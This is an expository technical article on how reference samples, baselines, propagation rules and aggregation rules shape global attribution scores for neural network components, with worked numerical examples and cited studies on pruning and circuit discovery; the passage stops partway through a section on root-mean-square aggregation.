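# Reference Samples and Aggregation in Global Attribution Scores for Neural Networks

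## From explaining one output to scoring a network's components

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into one or more numbers by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

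Attribution methods help explain why a network gave one photograph a high score for "corgi", which reading its millions or billions of weights does not reveal. They divide the score among the things that contributed to it. Researchers first applied these methods to inputs, to highlight the pixels that mattered. The same calculation also scores every internal component of the network, and averaging those scores over many inputs gives each component a single global score. Engineers use global scores to decide which components they can remove, and interpretability researchers use them to find the components behind a particular behaviour.

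### Components and local attributions

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can score and remove, such as a single weight, a neuron, a convolutional filter (a small grid of weights slid across an image to detect one pattern), or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text or image). Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) divided the image classifier ResNet-50 into 26,560 filters, and the transformer ViT-B-16 into 46,080 neurons and 144 attention heads. A filter has one activation for each position in an image, so they summed the scores over positions to get one number per filter.

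A local attribution explains one output for one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of signal. Component scores have the same form, but with one number per network component. For example, an output score of 5 might be divided into 2 from one component and 3 from another.

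In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that some applied papers misread such scores to mean that "increasing this feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score". They argue that no standard method supports this reading without strong extra assumptions. They also stress that there is no unique way to divide a prediction among its features, and cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

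A local score also can't be assumed to hold for the next input, because the activations change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same. A filter that detects fur may contribute heavily to the score of a dog photograph and nothing to that of a fire engine. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) measured whether scores carry over, using the image classifier VGG16 and five randomly chosen classes. They switched off either pixels or neurons in the first fully connected layer, from most to least influential, and tracked how fast the score of the predicted class fell. For each, they tried one order computed for the image at hand and one averaged over all images of its class. The averaged order did clearly worse for pixels but almost as well for neurons.

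That is encouraging for averaging component scores, since a neuron deep in the network can represent "wheel" wherever the wheel is in the image. But the averages covered only images of a single class, so the result gives no reason to expect the same across classes.

Ranking components by how active they are worked less well than ranking them by influence in the same experiments, though it would be simpler than any attribution. Leino and colleagues built single-class detectors by keeping only selected neurons of that layer. To match the original network's performance on the class, they needed as few as 1% of the neurons when they selected by influence, but at least half when they selected by average activation. A neuron can be very active on an image without affecting the output being explained.

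### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of the work on scoring components uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain image classifiers one image at a time. Its local scores are called relevances. The method first runs the input through the network and stores every activation. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score, $f(x)$, and computes the relevances of earlier neurons by working backwards one layer at a time.

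Take a neuron $j$ and the neurons $i$ in the layer below that feed it. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is its activation times the connecting weight, and the contributions add up to the total input of $j$:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

Neuron $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$. It passes this down in proportion to the contributions, so neuron $i$ gets the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

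A neuron usually feeds several others, and its relevance is the sum of the shares that come back from all of them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The shares of each $R_j$ add up to $R_j$, so the total is the same in every layer and equals the score being explained:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x)$$

This property, called conservation, means that relevance has the same unit as the output score, so a neuron with relevance 2 accounts for two points of that score. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a corgi beside a cat, where components that respond to the cat get negative relevance for "corgi".

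Conservation alone does not make a good explanation. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy. Conservation is also not exact in practice. If neuron $j$ has a bias $b_j$, which is included in $z_j$, the inputs' shares add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, and the rest goes to the bias.

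The basic formula has a more serious weakness. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares explode. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, which sum to 0.1. The basic rule passes down 100 and −98. Those numbers do add up to 2, but they would swamp every other relevance in the layer. Several variants of the rule deal with this, and on the same neuron they give quite different answers:

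| Rule | Relevance of first input | Relevance of second input | Total passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −98 | 2 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 3.9 | −1.9 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator. This damps the explosion, but the constant absorbs some of the relevance, half of it in this example. The value in the table is large for illustration. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues set it to one millionth, which does little more than prevent division by zero.

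The positive-only rule, also called z⁺ or α₁β₀, drops every negative contribution and divides the relevance among the rest. It is stable and conserves total relevance, but it leaves out evidence against the class. The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but gives the positive ones extra weight.

The choice matters for component scores. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019), which proposed relevance as a criterion for removing parts of a network, adopted the positive-only rule, partly because its scores should change less abruptly than gradient-based ones when the inputs change a little. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues later got their best results by computing both positive and negative relevance and removing the components closest to zero first. They reasoned that a component with strongly negative relevance affects the output, whereas one near zero hardly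 affects it in either direction.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need further rules because two of their operations break conservation. Attention heads multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, and normalisation layers divide by a spread that also depends on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two kinds of fix. One holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their forward-run values, so that relevance flows only through the content the heads carry. The other, AttnLRP, also sends relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights.

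Relevance can also be lost in less obvious places. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in models that encode word position at the input, the total fails to add up if the explanation leaves out the relevance of the position codes. *HiLRP* (2026) adds a safeguard for vision transformers because some normalisation layers can silently set the relevance of deep layers to zero. Even when the total adds up, relevance can be poorly distributed. These rules replace nonlinear steps with linear approximations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that this preserves the total locally but can introduce errors where activations interact nonlinearly.

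### Gradient-based scores

The main alternative starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score that costs a single backward pass, and for linear layers it coincides with the basic LRP rule, as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, note. Its known failure is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although the input plainly changed the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

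$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extends the idea to hidden neurons under the name conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) show in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a neuron's total conductance equals path integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer.

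Sundararajan and colleagues also object to LRP on principle because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function with different wiring. Sarpong and Commey, however, count the standard rules as avoiding this problem on certain architectures. The objection is strong for input features but seems weaker for component scores, where the wiring itself is under study.

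### Averaging over reference samples

In a small example of moving from local to global scores, two hidden neurons feed one output, with weights 1 and 3 and no bias. Because this step is purely linear, each neuron's relevance is its contribution to the output.

| | Neuron 1 (weight 1) | Neuron 2 (weight 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, activations (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sample 2, activations (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
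| Mean relevance | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Neuron 2 ranks first on sample 1, but neuron 1 ranks first globally, and both rankings are correct. Someone choosing one neuron to remove based on the means would remove neuron 2, which leaves the output on sample 2 unchanged but cuts the output on sample 1 from 5 to 2. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much inputs like sample 1 matter, and using the mean weights the two samples equally.

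The general formula is the one in the bottom row. For a component $k$ and reference samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the global score is the mean relevance:

$$\bar{R}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_k(x_i)$$

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues rank components by this number, or by its absolute value, and remove the lowest-ranked first. Where conservation holds for each sample, the global scores within a layer sum to the mean output over the reference samples, which is 4.5 in the example. A component's global score is therefore the share assigned to it of an average output over a particular set of inputs.

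Changing the collection of reference samples can change the ranking even when the network stays the same. If a fraction $p$ of the samples look like sample 1 and the rest like sample 2, neuron 1 scores $4 - 2p$ and neuron 2 scores $3p$. Neuron 2 ranks higher only when $p$ exceeds 0.8.

Once the network, its components and the output to explain are settled, a global score depends on four choices:

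- the reference samples, meaning the inputs over which the average runs;
- the baseline, meaning the input or activation that stands for "absent" when a method measures a contribution;
- the aggregation rule, for which the mean absolute value or the median could replace the plain mean;
- the attribution method, including the propagation rule if the method is LRP.

The attribution method can make a large difference even when the reference data stay the same, and a method that works on one architecture can do worse than random removal on another. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues restricted several ImageNet classifiers to three classes, scored their components on ten reference images per class, and measured how much they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. In ViT-B-16, they could remove 64% of the attention heads using the epsilon rule. They could remove only 44% using the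 positive-only rule of Yeom and colleagues and 39% using integrated gradients, both less than the 47% they could remove at random. On the convolutional network ResNet-18, they could remove 18% using the positive-only rule, compared with 5% at random and 41% using their best combination of rules.

Language models show a similar spread. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two fast scores with activation patching, a slow and direct measurement that replaces a component's activation with its value on a second prompt and records the change in the output. Both scores multiply the difference between the two activations by a sensitivity, which attribution patching takes from the gradient and their own method takes from LRP. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large,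 the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for the gradient version and 0.956 for the LRP version. That gap was among the largest, but the LRP version did better on all eight models they tried.

### What global scores are for

The oldest of the three main uses is pruning, which means removing components to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Yeom and colleagues report that VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. A user who needs only two of a network's ten possible outputs is running many components they don't need. The second use is finding circuits, small sets of components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The third is removing unwanted behaviour.

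Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, do all three on language models with the same mean formula, changing mainly the reference set. For compression, they average over general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and prune the components with the lowest scores. To find a circuit, they average over prompts that all pose one task, then prune for as long as performance on the task stays above a threshold, and take the remaining components as the circuit. To make a model less toxic, they compute scores separately on general text and on samples that elicit toxic replies, then prune the components that matter for the toxic replies but not for general text. Their method relies on the choice of reference samples, which they write "strongly influence" which parameters come out as relevant.

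Each use depends on the assumption that the network doesn't need low-scoring components, at least for the purpose in hand. The usual check is a deletion test, which removes components or input features in order of their scores and records how the model's output or accuracy changes. If the scores are right, removing the lowest-scored components should do little damage, and removing the highest-scored ones should do a lot.

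## Reference samples and baseline inputs are different choices

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use "reference samples" for the inputs over which they average relevance. Other attribution papers often use "reference" differently. Sarpong and Commey use it for the input against which a method compares a prediction, which most authors call the baseline. Users of SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods, supply a whole set of baselines, called "background data". Reference samples and baselines are easy to confuse because both are inputs and both affect the ranking. A global score summarises the predictions for the reference samples, and the baseline determines what counts as "absent" when explaining each of those predictions.

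### Two ways to change a ranking

Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input (1, 5), for which the output is 8. In a linear function, each input contributes its weight times its distance from the baseline. Against the baseline (0, 0), the contributions are 3 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first. Against (0, 4), they are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Keeping the baseline at zero and adding a second reference sample, (5, 5), also puts $x_1$ first:

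| Reference samples | Baseline | Mean contribution of $x_1$ | Mean contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (0, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 5) | (0, 4) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 5) and (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 9 | 5 |

With weights $w_k$, a baseline $b$ and reference samples whose mean is $\bar{x}$, the mean contribution of input $k$ is $w_k(\bar{x}_k - b_k)$. Raising $b_k$ by 4 therefore has the same effect as lowering input $k$ by 4 in every reference sample, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which change was made.

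In a nonlinear function, the baseline also affects how much credit each input gets for an interaction. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is 1 in both the baseline and the input.

A climate example shows how the baseline changes the question that attributions answer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. The same network's prediction for 2022 was explained using three different baselines. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they spread across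 the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and midlatitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explain only what made 2022 cooler by 0.3°C, and they are all small.

### Scores defined against a baseline

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several scores that differ mainly in how they treat absent features. Most of them build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among players. For a model, the rule adds features one at a time in a random order and credits each with the average change in output when it is added. This requires defining an output $v(S)$ for when only the features in a set $S$ have been added.

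Baseline Shapley takes those features from the input $x$ and all the others from the baseline $x'$. With $N$ as the set of all features, the output at that stage and the resulting score are

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

$$\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x') = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

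Random Baseline Shapley replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$, so that $v(S)$ becomes the average of $f(x_S; x'_{N\setminus S})$ over baselines drawn from $D$. The result is the same as averaging the finished scores:

$$\mathrm{RBS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x')\bigr]$$

Integrated gradients, by contrast, moves all the features together along the straight line from baseline to input, and multiplies each feature's average gradient along that line by $x_i - x'_i$. Both methods divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, but sometimes differently. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients evaluates darker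 versions of the photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley evaluates images that mix the photograph's pixels with black ones, which are less like the network's training data.

### Averaging over two sets at once

Any constant baseline has a blind spot. Where the input equals the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and so is the score. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on an ImageNet classifier, where integrated gradients with a black baseline fails to highlight black pixels. Its remedy, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines $x'$ drawn from a dataset $D$. With $\alpha$ as a position on the line from baseline to input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is

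$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U[0,1]}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, each draw picks one baseline and one position on the line, and the method averages the results, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that most attribution methods allow the same kind of averaging.

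Expected gradients still explains one input at a time. A global score then averages over reference samples as well, which brings in a second set of inputs. Let $\phi_k(x, b)$ be the contribution of feature or component $k$ to the output for $x$, measured against the baseline $b$. With reference samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and baselines $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the plain double average is

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_k(x_i, b_j)\right)$$

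In this formula, swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of the score, both for integrated gradients and for Baseline Shapley. If the same samples serve as reference samples and as baselines, every pair appears once in each order, so the scores cancel and their average is exactly zero, whatever the network computes. If the two sets are separate draws from the same data, the average is only sampling noise. Taking the absolute value of the inner average before averaging over the reference samples avoids the cancellation. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) notes that many common tools do this.

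The two sets also produce separate sampling errors. Every reference sample shares the same draw of baselines, so adding reference samples can't remove the error from having too few baselines.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues made an early measurement of that error in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022). They trained a small network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from variables such as age and heart rate. They computed SHAP values for a fixed set of 13,476 patients, redrawing the background data 100 times at each of several sizes. To compare two rankings of the variables, they split each into quarters and measured the overlap between matching quarters with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union.

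The average overlap was 0.868 with 100 background samples, the number SHAP's documentation suggested, and 0.924 with 1,000. The exact order was much less stable: a stricter measure of whether the same variables directly follow one another rose only from 0.432 to 0.644. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved most. With 100 samples, the overlap from the top quarter to the bottom was 0.90, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.95.

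The explained patients never changed, so all of this variation came from the baselines. The study used one dataset and one small model with about twenty variables, so its sample sizes are a poor guide for ranking thousands of components.

### The search for a neutral baseline

Averaging over many baselines would be unnecessary if a single baseline represented the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is near zero. The contributions then add up to almost the whole output, and a reader can interpret them as facts about the input alone. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a black image works because it contains no objects. In text models, training tends to shrink the vectors for unimportant words, which makes the zero vector a natural choice. A single baseline also helps with global scores because every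 reference sample is compared with the same input.

A near-zero score is not enough, however. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and that the attributions would then contain artefacts of the alteration. Many unaltered inputs can also meet the condition. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the function $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Choosing among these does not affect the attribution, because the function's only input receives the whole output in every case. When a function has two inputs, the choice can change the attributions substantially. In the linear example, (0, 0) and (−1, 3) both have a score of zero, but the first gives contributions of 3 and 5 and the second gives 6 and 2.

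The effect on real classifiers is large. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports tests of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with the same ResNet-18. On a faithfulness measure where higher is better, it scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. A rival called guided integrated gradients did better with the first two baselines but worse with the third. A comparison of attribution methods can therefore turn on the baseline. (Such tests also need a replacement value for deleted pixels, which is a separate choice.)

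Some researchers give up on neutrality and choose a baseline that fits the comparison they care about. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a recording of the heart at rest. For tumour detection in tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) draws baselines from tumour-free slides, arguing that the dataset mean tends to favour the dominant class. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age would then receive no credit, leaving only things the applicant can change. These choices are defensible because the baselines aren't meant to represent "nothing", but a component that ranks low under one of them may be irrelevant only to that comparison.

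Others have tried to derive neutrality from the model. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output does not favour any class, and within the data distribution. It should also be the closest such point to the input being explained. This last condition keeps the path between baseline and input from crossing the boundary several times, which in their examples corrupts the accumulated gradients. Their search algorithm moves a candidate towards random samples of whichever class has the lower predicted probability, in steps that shrink as that probability approaches one half. They tested it only on synthetic data with two classes.

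In the linear example, with the boundary at $f = 0$, the closest-point condition makes (−1.4, 4.2) the baseline for (1, 5), and the contributions are 7.2 and 0.8. For any linear score, the contributions against the closest boundary point are proportional to the squared weights. The ranking is therefore identical for every input, and on the positive side of the boundary no feature can count as evidence against the class. Morasso and colleagues regard positive attributions as an advantage, but in this case the local explanation depends on the input only through its distance from the boundary. Each reference sample would also have its own baseline, so a global score would average over different comparisons.

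*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the baseline by the model's output. It takes "no information" to mean that the model gives every class the same probability, an idea adopted from earlier work on maximum-entropy baselines, such as *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022). The method changes the input step by step so that the predictions approximately follow the shortest path to the uniform distribution, under a standard measure of distance between distributions, and adds up the gradients along the way. Across six ImageNet classifiers, its clearest gain was on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring measure, and it was only competitive on others.

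Moving step by step toward an input with a uniform prediction removes the need to decide whether black or grey represents "nothing". But many different inputs can produce a uniform prediction, and the starting point and the rules for each step determine which one the method approaches. The contributions add up to the difference between the original output and the output at the input the method reaches, so that input is still a baseline, though the algorithm now determines it.

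### Baselines built into the method

Plain gradients need no baseline because they measure the output's sensitivity at one point and don't divide the output up. Integrated gradients, conductance, SHAP and DeepLIFT all need an explicit baseline. Deng and colleagues explain that DeepLIFT divides scores much as LRP's epsilon rule does, but applies the rule to differences from a preset baseline.

LRP does not require the user to choose a baseline, but Higgs and colleagues argue that the choice of propagation rule implicitly sets one. In their account, each rule compares a neuron's inputs with a nearby point at which the neuron's output would be zero. The basic rule reaches that point by shrinking all the inputs to zero. The positive-only rule shrinks only the inputs with positive contributions. The gamma rule shrinks all the inputs, but shrinks those with positive contributions faster.

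This accounts for the very different answers that the rules gave for a neuron with relevance 2 and contributions of 5 and −4.9:

| Rule | Contributions at the implicit baseline | Change from baseline to input | Resulting relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 and 0 | 5 and −4.9 | 100 and −98 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 4.80 and −4.80 | 0.196 and −0.096 | 3.9 and −1.9 |
| Positive contributions only | 4.9 and −4.9 | 0.1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

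In each row, the changes add up to the neuron's total input of 0.1, and multiplying them by 20 scales that total to the relevance of 2. The positive-only rule gives the second input no relevance because that input is already at its baseline value, like a black pixel when the baseline is a black image.

These baselines belong to individual neurons, so in general no single input to the network corresponds to them. One exception is the epsilon rule in a ReLU network without biases. Sarpong and Commey report that the rule then reduces to gradient times input, which uses the all-zero input as its baseline. Higgs and colleagues compared the rules on a small network that forecasts a chaotic system of three variables. The scores from gradient times input correlated at 0.95 with those from the epsilon and gamma rules, but at only 0.68 with those from the positive-only rule.

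A zero baseline is justified for pruning in a way that it isn't for pixels, because removing a neuron usually means fixing its activation at zero. A score measured against zero activation therefore describes the change the engineer is about to make.

### The corrupted input in circuit searches

Activation patching, which researchers use to find circuits in language models, depends on a baseline, though they seldom call it that. One common version replaces an activation from a clean prompt with the corresponding activation from a corrupted prompt, a copy of the clean prompt altered to change the correct answer. The corrupted activation stands for "absent", so the corrupted prompt serves as the baseline input.

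The faster approximation, attribution patching, makes the parallel explicit. For a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $c$, it estimates the change in the output from patching component $k$ as

$$\bigl(a_k(c) - a_k(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}(x)$$

where $a_k$ is the component's activation. Apart from the sign, this is the gradient times the distance from a baseline. Setting $a_k(c)$ to zero gives the gradient times the activation.

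Corrupted prompts also share the blind spot of constant baselines. Suppose the clean prompt is "Anna and Paul were in the garden, and Paul gave a flower to", and the corrupted prompt has Anna as the giver. A component that only detects that a name should come next would have the same activation in both runs, so it would score zero even if the model could not answer without it. Comparing the clean prompt with unrelated text could bring that component back into the circuit. Both results would be valid, because the first comparison tests for what selects the right name and the second for everything that helps produce a name.

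Circuit searches also pair the two sets of inputs, where expected gradients averages over all combinations. Each clean prompt $x_i$ has its own corrupted partner $c_i$, and the global score is

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_k(x_i, c_i)$$

Drawing new pairs of clean and corrupted prompts changes both the reference samples and the baselines. To find out which change moved a component up or down the ranking, a researcher has to keep the clean prompts and vary only the corruption, or vary the clean prompts under a fixed baseline such as zero activation.

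## How scores from many samples are combined

Once a researcher has chosen the reference samples and the baseline, each component has one local score per sample. The mean is one way to combine these scores into a global score, but other aggregation rules can rank a different component first for pruning.

### Five rules and what they measure

Suppose three components have these relevances on four reference samples:

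| Component | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Five common rules give these global scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Pruned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| Absolute value of the mean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Root mean square | 4 | 1 | 3 | B |
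| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | A or C |

The signed mean ranks the components C, B, A, while the mean absolute value ranks them A, C, B. The median puts B first. We can treat each relevance as the amount by which removing the component would lower the output, although this is only an approximation in a real network. Removing A would lower two outputs by 4 and raise the other two by 4. The average output would not change, so A's signed mean is 0, but every output would move by 4, so its mean absolute value is 4. The mean absolute value seems the more natural choice for pruning a classifier, because accuracy depends on individual predictions. The signed mean suits explaining where the average score of a class comes from.

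The root mean square squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. It also ignores signs, but it gives large scores extra weight, so C rises from 1.5 to 3. Its square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so a component can score highly by contributing either steadily or erratically.

The median is the middle score across the samples. It protects a ranking against a single outlier, such as an extremely large share produced by the basic LRP rule. But it hides the importance of a component that matters on fewer than half the samples. If the reference set covers three classes equally, a component that matters for only one of them has a median of zero, so an engineer pruning by median score would remove it early.

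Researchers also have to decide what to divide the combined score by. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) scores words for text classifiers, using a local method that marks a word if the prediction usually stays the same when the rest of the text changes. Ranking words by their number of marks favours common words, because a word like "the" is marked by accident often enough to rank highly. Dividing by the number of times a word occurs favours rare words, since a word that occurs once and is marked once gets a perfect score. On one set of toy reviews, the top words were "not", "but", "it" and "the" when ranked by number of marks, and "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding" when ranked by marks per occurrence.

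Mor and colleagues then deleted the top 20 words and measured how much the probability of the class fell. Dividing by the number of occurrences did worse than the other main rules. Ranking by raw counts did about as well as a more elaborate rule of their own, even though the raw-count list contained words like "the", so this test did not reveal whether a list included such words.

Filters and attention heads are used on every sample, so their ranking is the same whether scores are summed or averaged. The problem returns if a researcher averages only over the samples on which a component is active. C would then score 6 and rank first based on a single sample.

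### Whether to prune negative or near-zero components first

The signed mean and its absolute value are equal in the table because none of the means is negative. They would differ for a component D that scores −2 on every sample. The signed mean would rank D last, so an engineer would prune it first. With the absolute value of the mean, D would score 2 and rank at the top, and A would still be pruned first.

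One argument for pruning D first is that it lowers the correct class's score on every sample, so removing it should raise that score. But D clearly affects the output, while A's average effect is zero.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that starting near zero works best by searching over LRP settings, including whether to replace each mean with its absolute value. They ran six separate searches, one for the filters of each of four convolutional networks, one for the attention heads of ViT-B-16, and one for its linear-layer neurons. The best setting used the absolute value in all six.

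They also recorded how much performance changed when they altered one setting and kept the others constant. Altering the sign switch made a difference of 0.120 on VGG-16, 0.205 on ResNet-50 and 0.061 on the attention heads. They list no figure for the other three cases. Performance is presumably their usual measure, accuracy averaged over 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%. Their best ResNet-50 result was 0.72 and random pruning scored 0.37, so 0.205 is a large difference. On VGG-16 and the attention heads, changing the switch made a larger difference than changing the propagation rule in any one part of the network.

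One possible reason is that accuracy depends on the gap between the correct class's score and the scores of other classes. If a component lowers the correct class's score a little and another class's score a lot, removing it makes mistakes more likely.

The experiment does not settle whether to take the absolute value before or after combining samples. The paper's main text takes it after averaging, which gives A a score of 0. An appendix formula for attention heads takes it before summing, which would rank A first. It is unclear which rule produced the best result for the heads, and the paper does not compare the two.

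Yeom and colleagues use a positive-only rule that never produces a negative relevance, so the signed mean, its absolute value and the mean absolute value are all equal.

### The argument for squaring

Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, make a case for the root mean square. Their tool looks for changes in gene regulation between two groups of cells, such as cells from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It trains a model on each group, computes SHAP values for both models on the same samples, and combines the differences into one score per gene. They acknowledge that most people use the mean absolute value, and they defend their own choice with a linear model. For independent inputs, SHAP gives the usual linear contribution, with the input's average as the baseline:

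$$\phi_k(x) = w_k\,(x_k - \mathbb{E}[x_k])$$

The root mean square over many samples is then

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\phi_k(x)^2]} = |w_k|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_k)}$$

If every input has a variance of 1, this is simply $|w_k|$, which people already use to rank the inputs of a linear model.

The mean absolute value gives the same ranking as the root mean square when all the inputs have distributions of the same shape, because it shrinks every score by the same factor. The two rules differ for inputs that are rarely active. If an on-off input is on in 1% of samples and is rescaled to a variance of 1, the mean absolute value gives it a score of about $0.2\,|w_k|$, compared with $|w_k|$ for an input that is on half the time. The root mean square gives $|w_k|$ for both.

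The argument's assumptions mostly fail for the components of a deep network:

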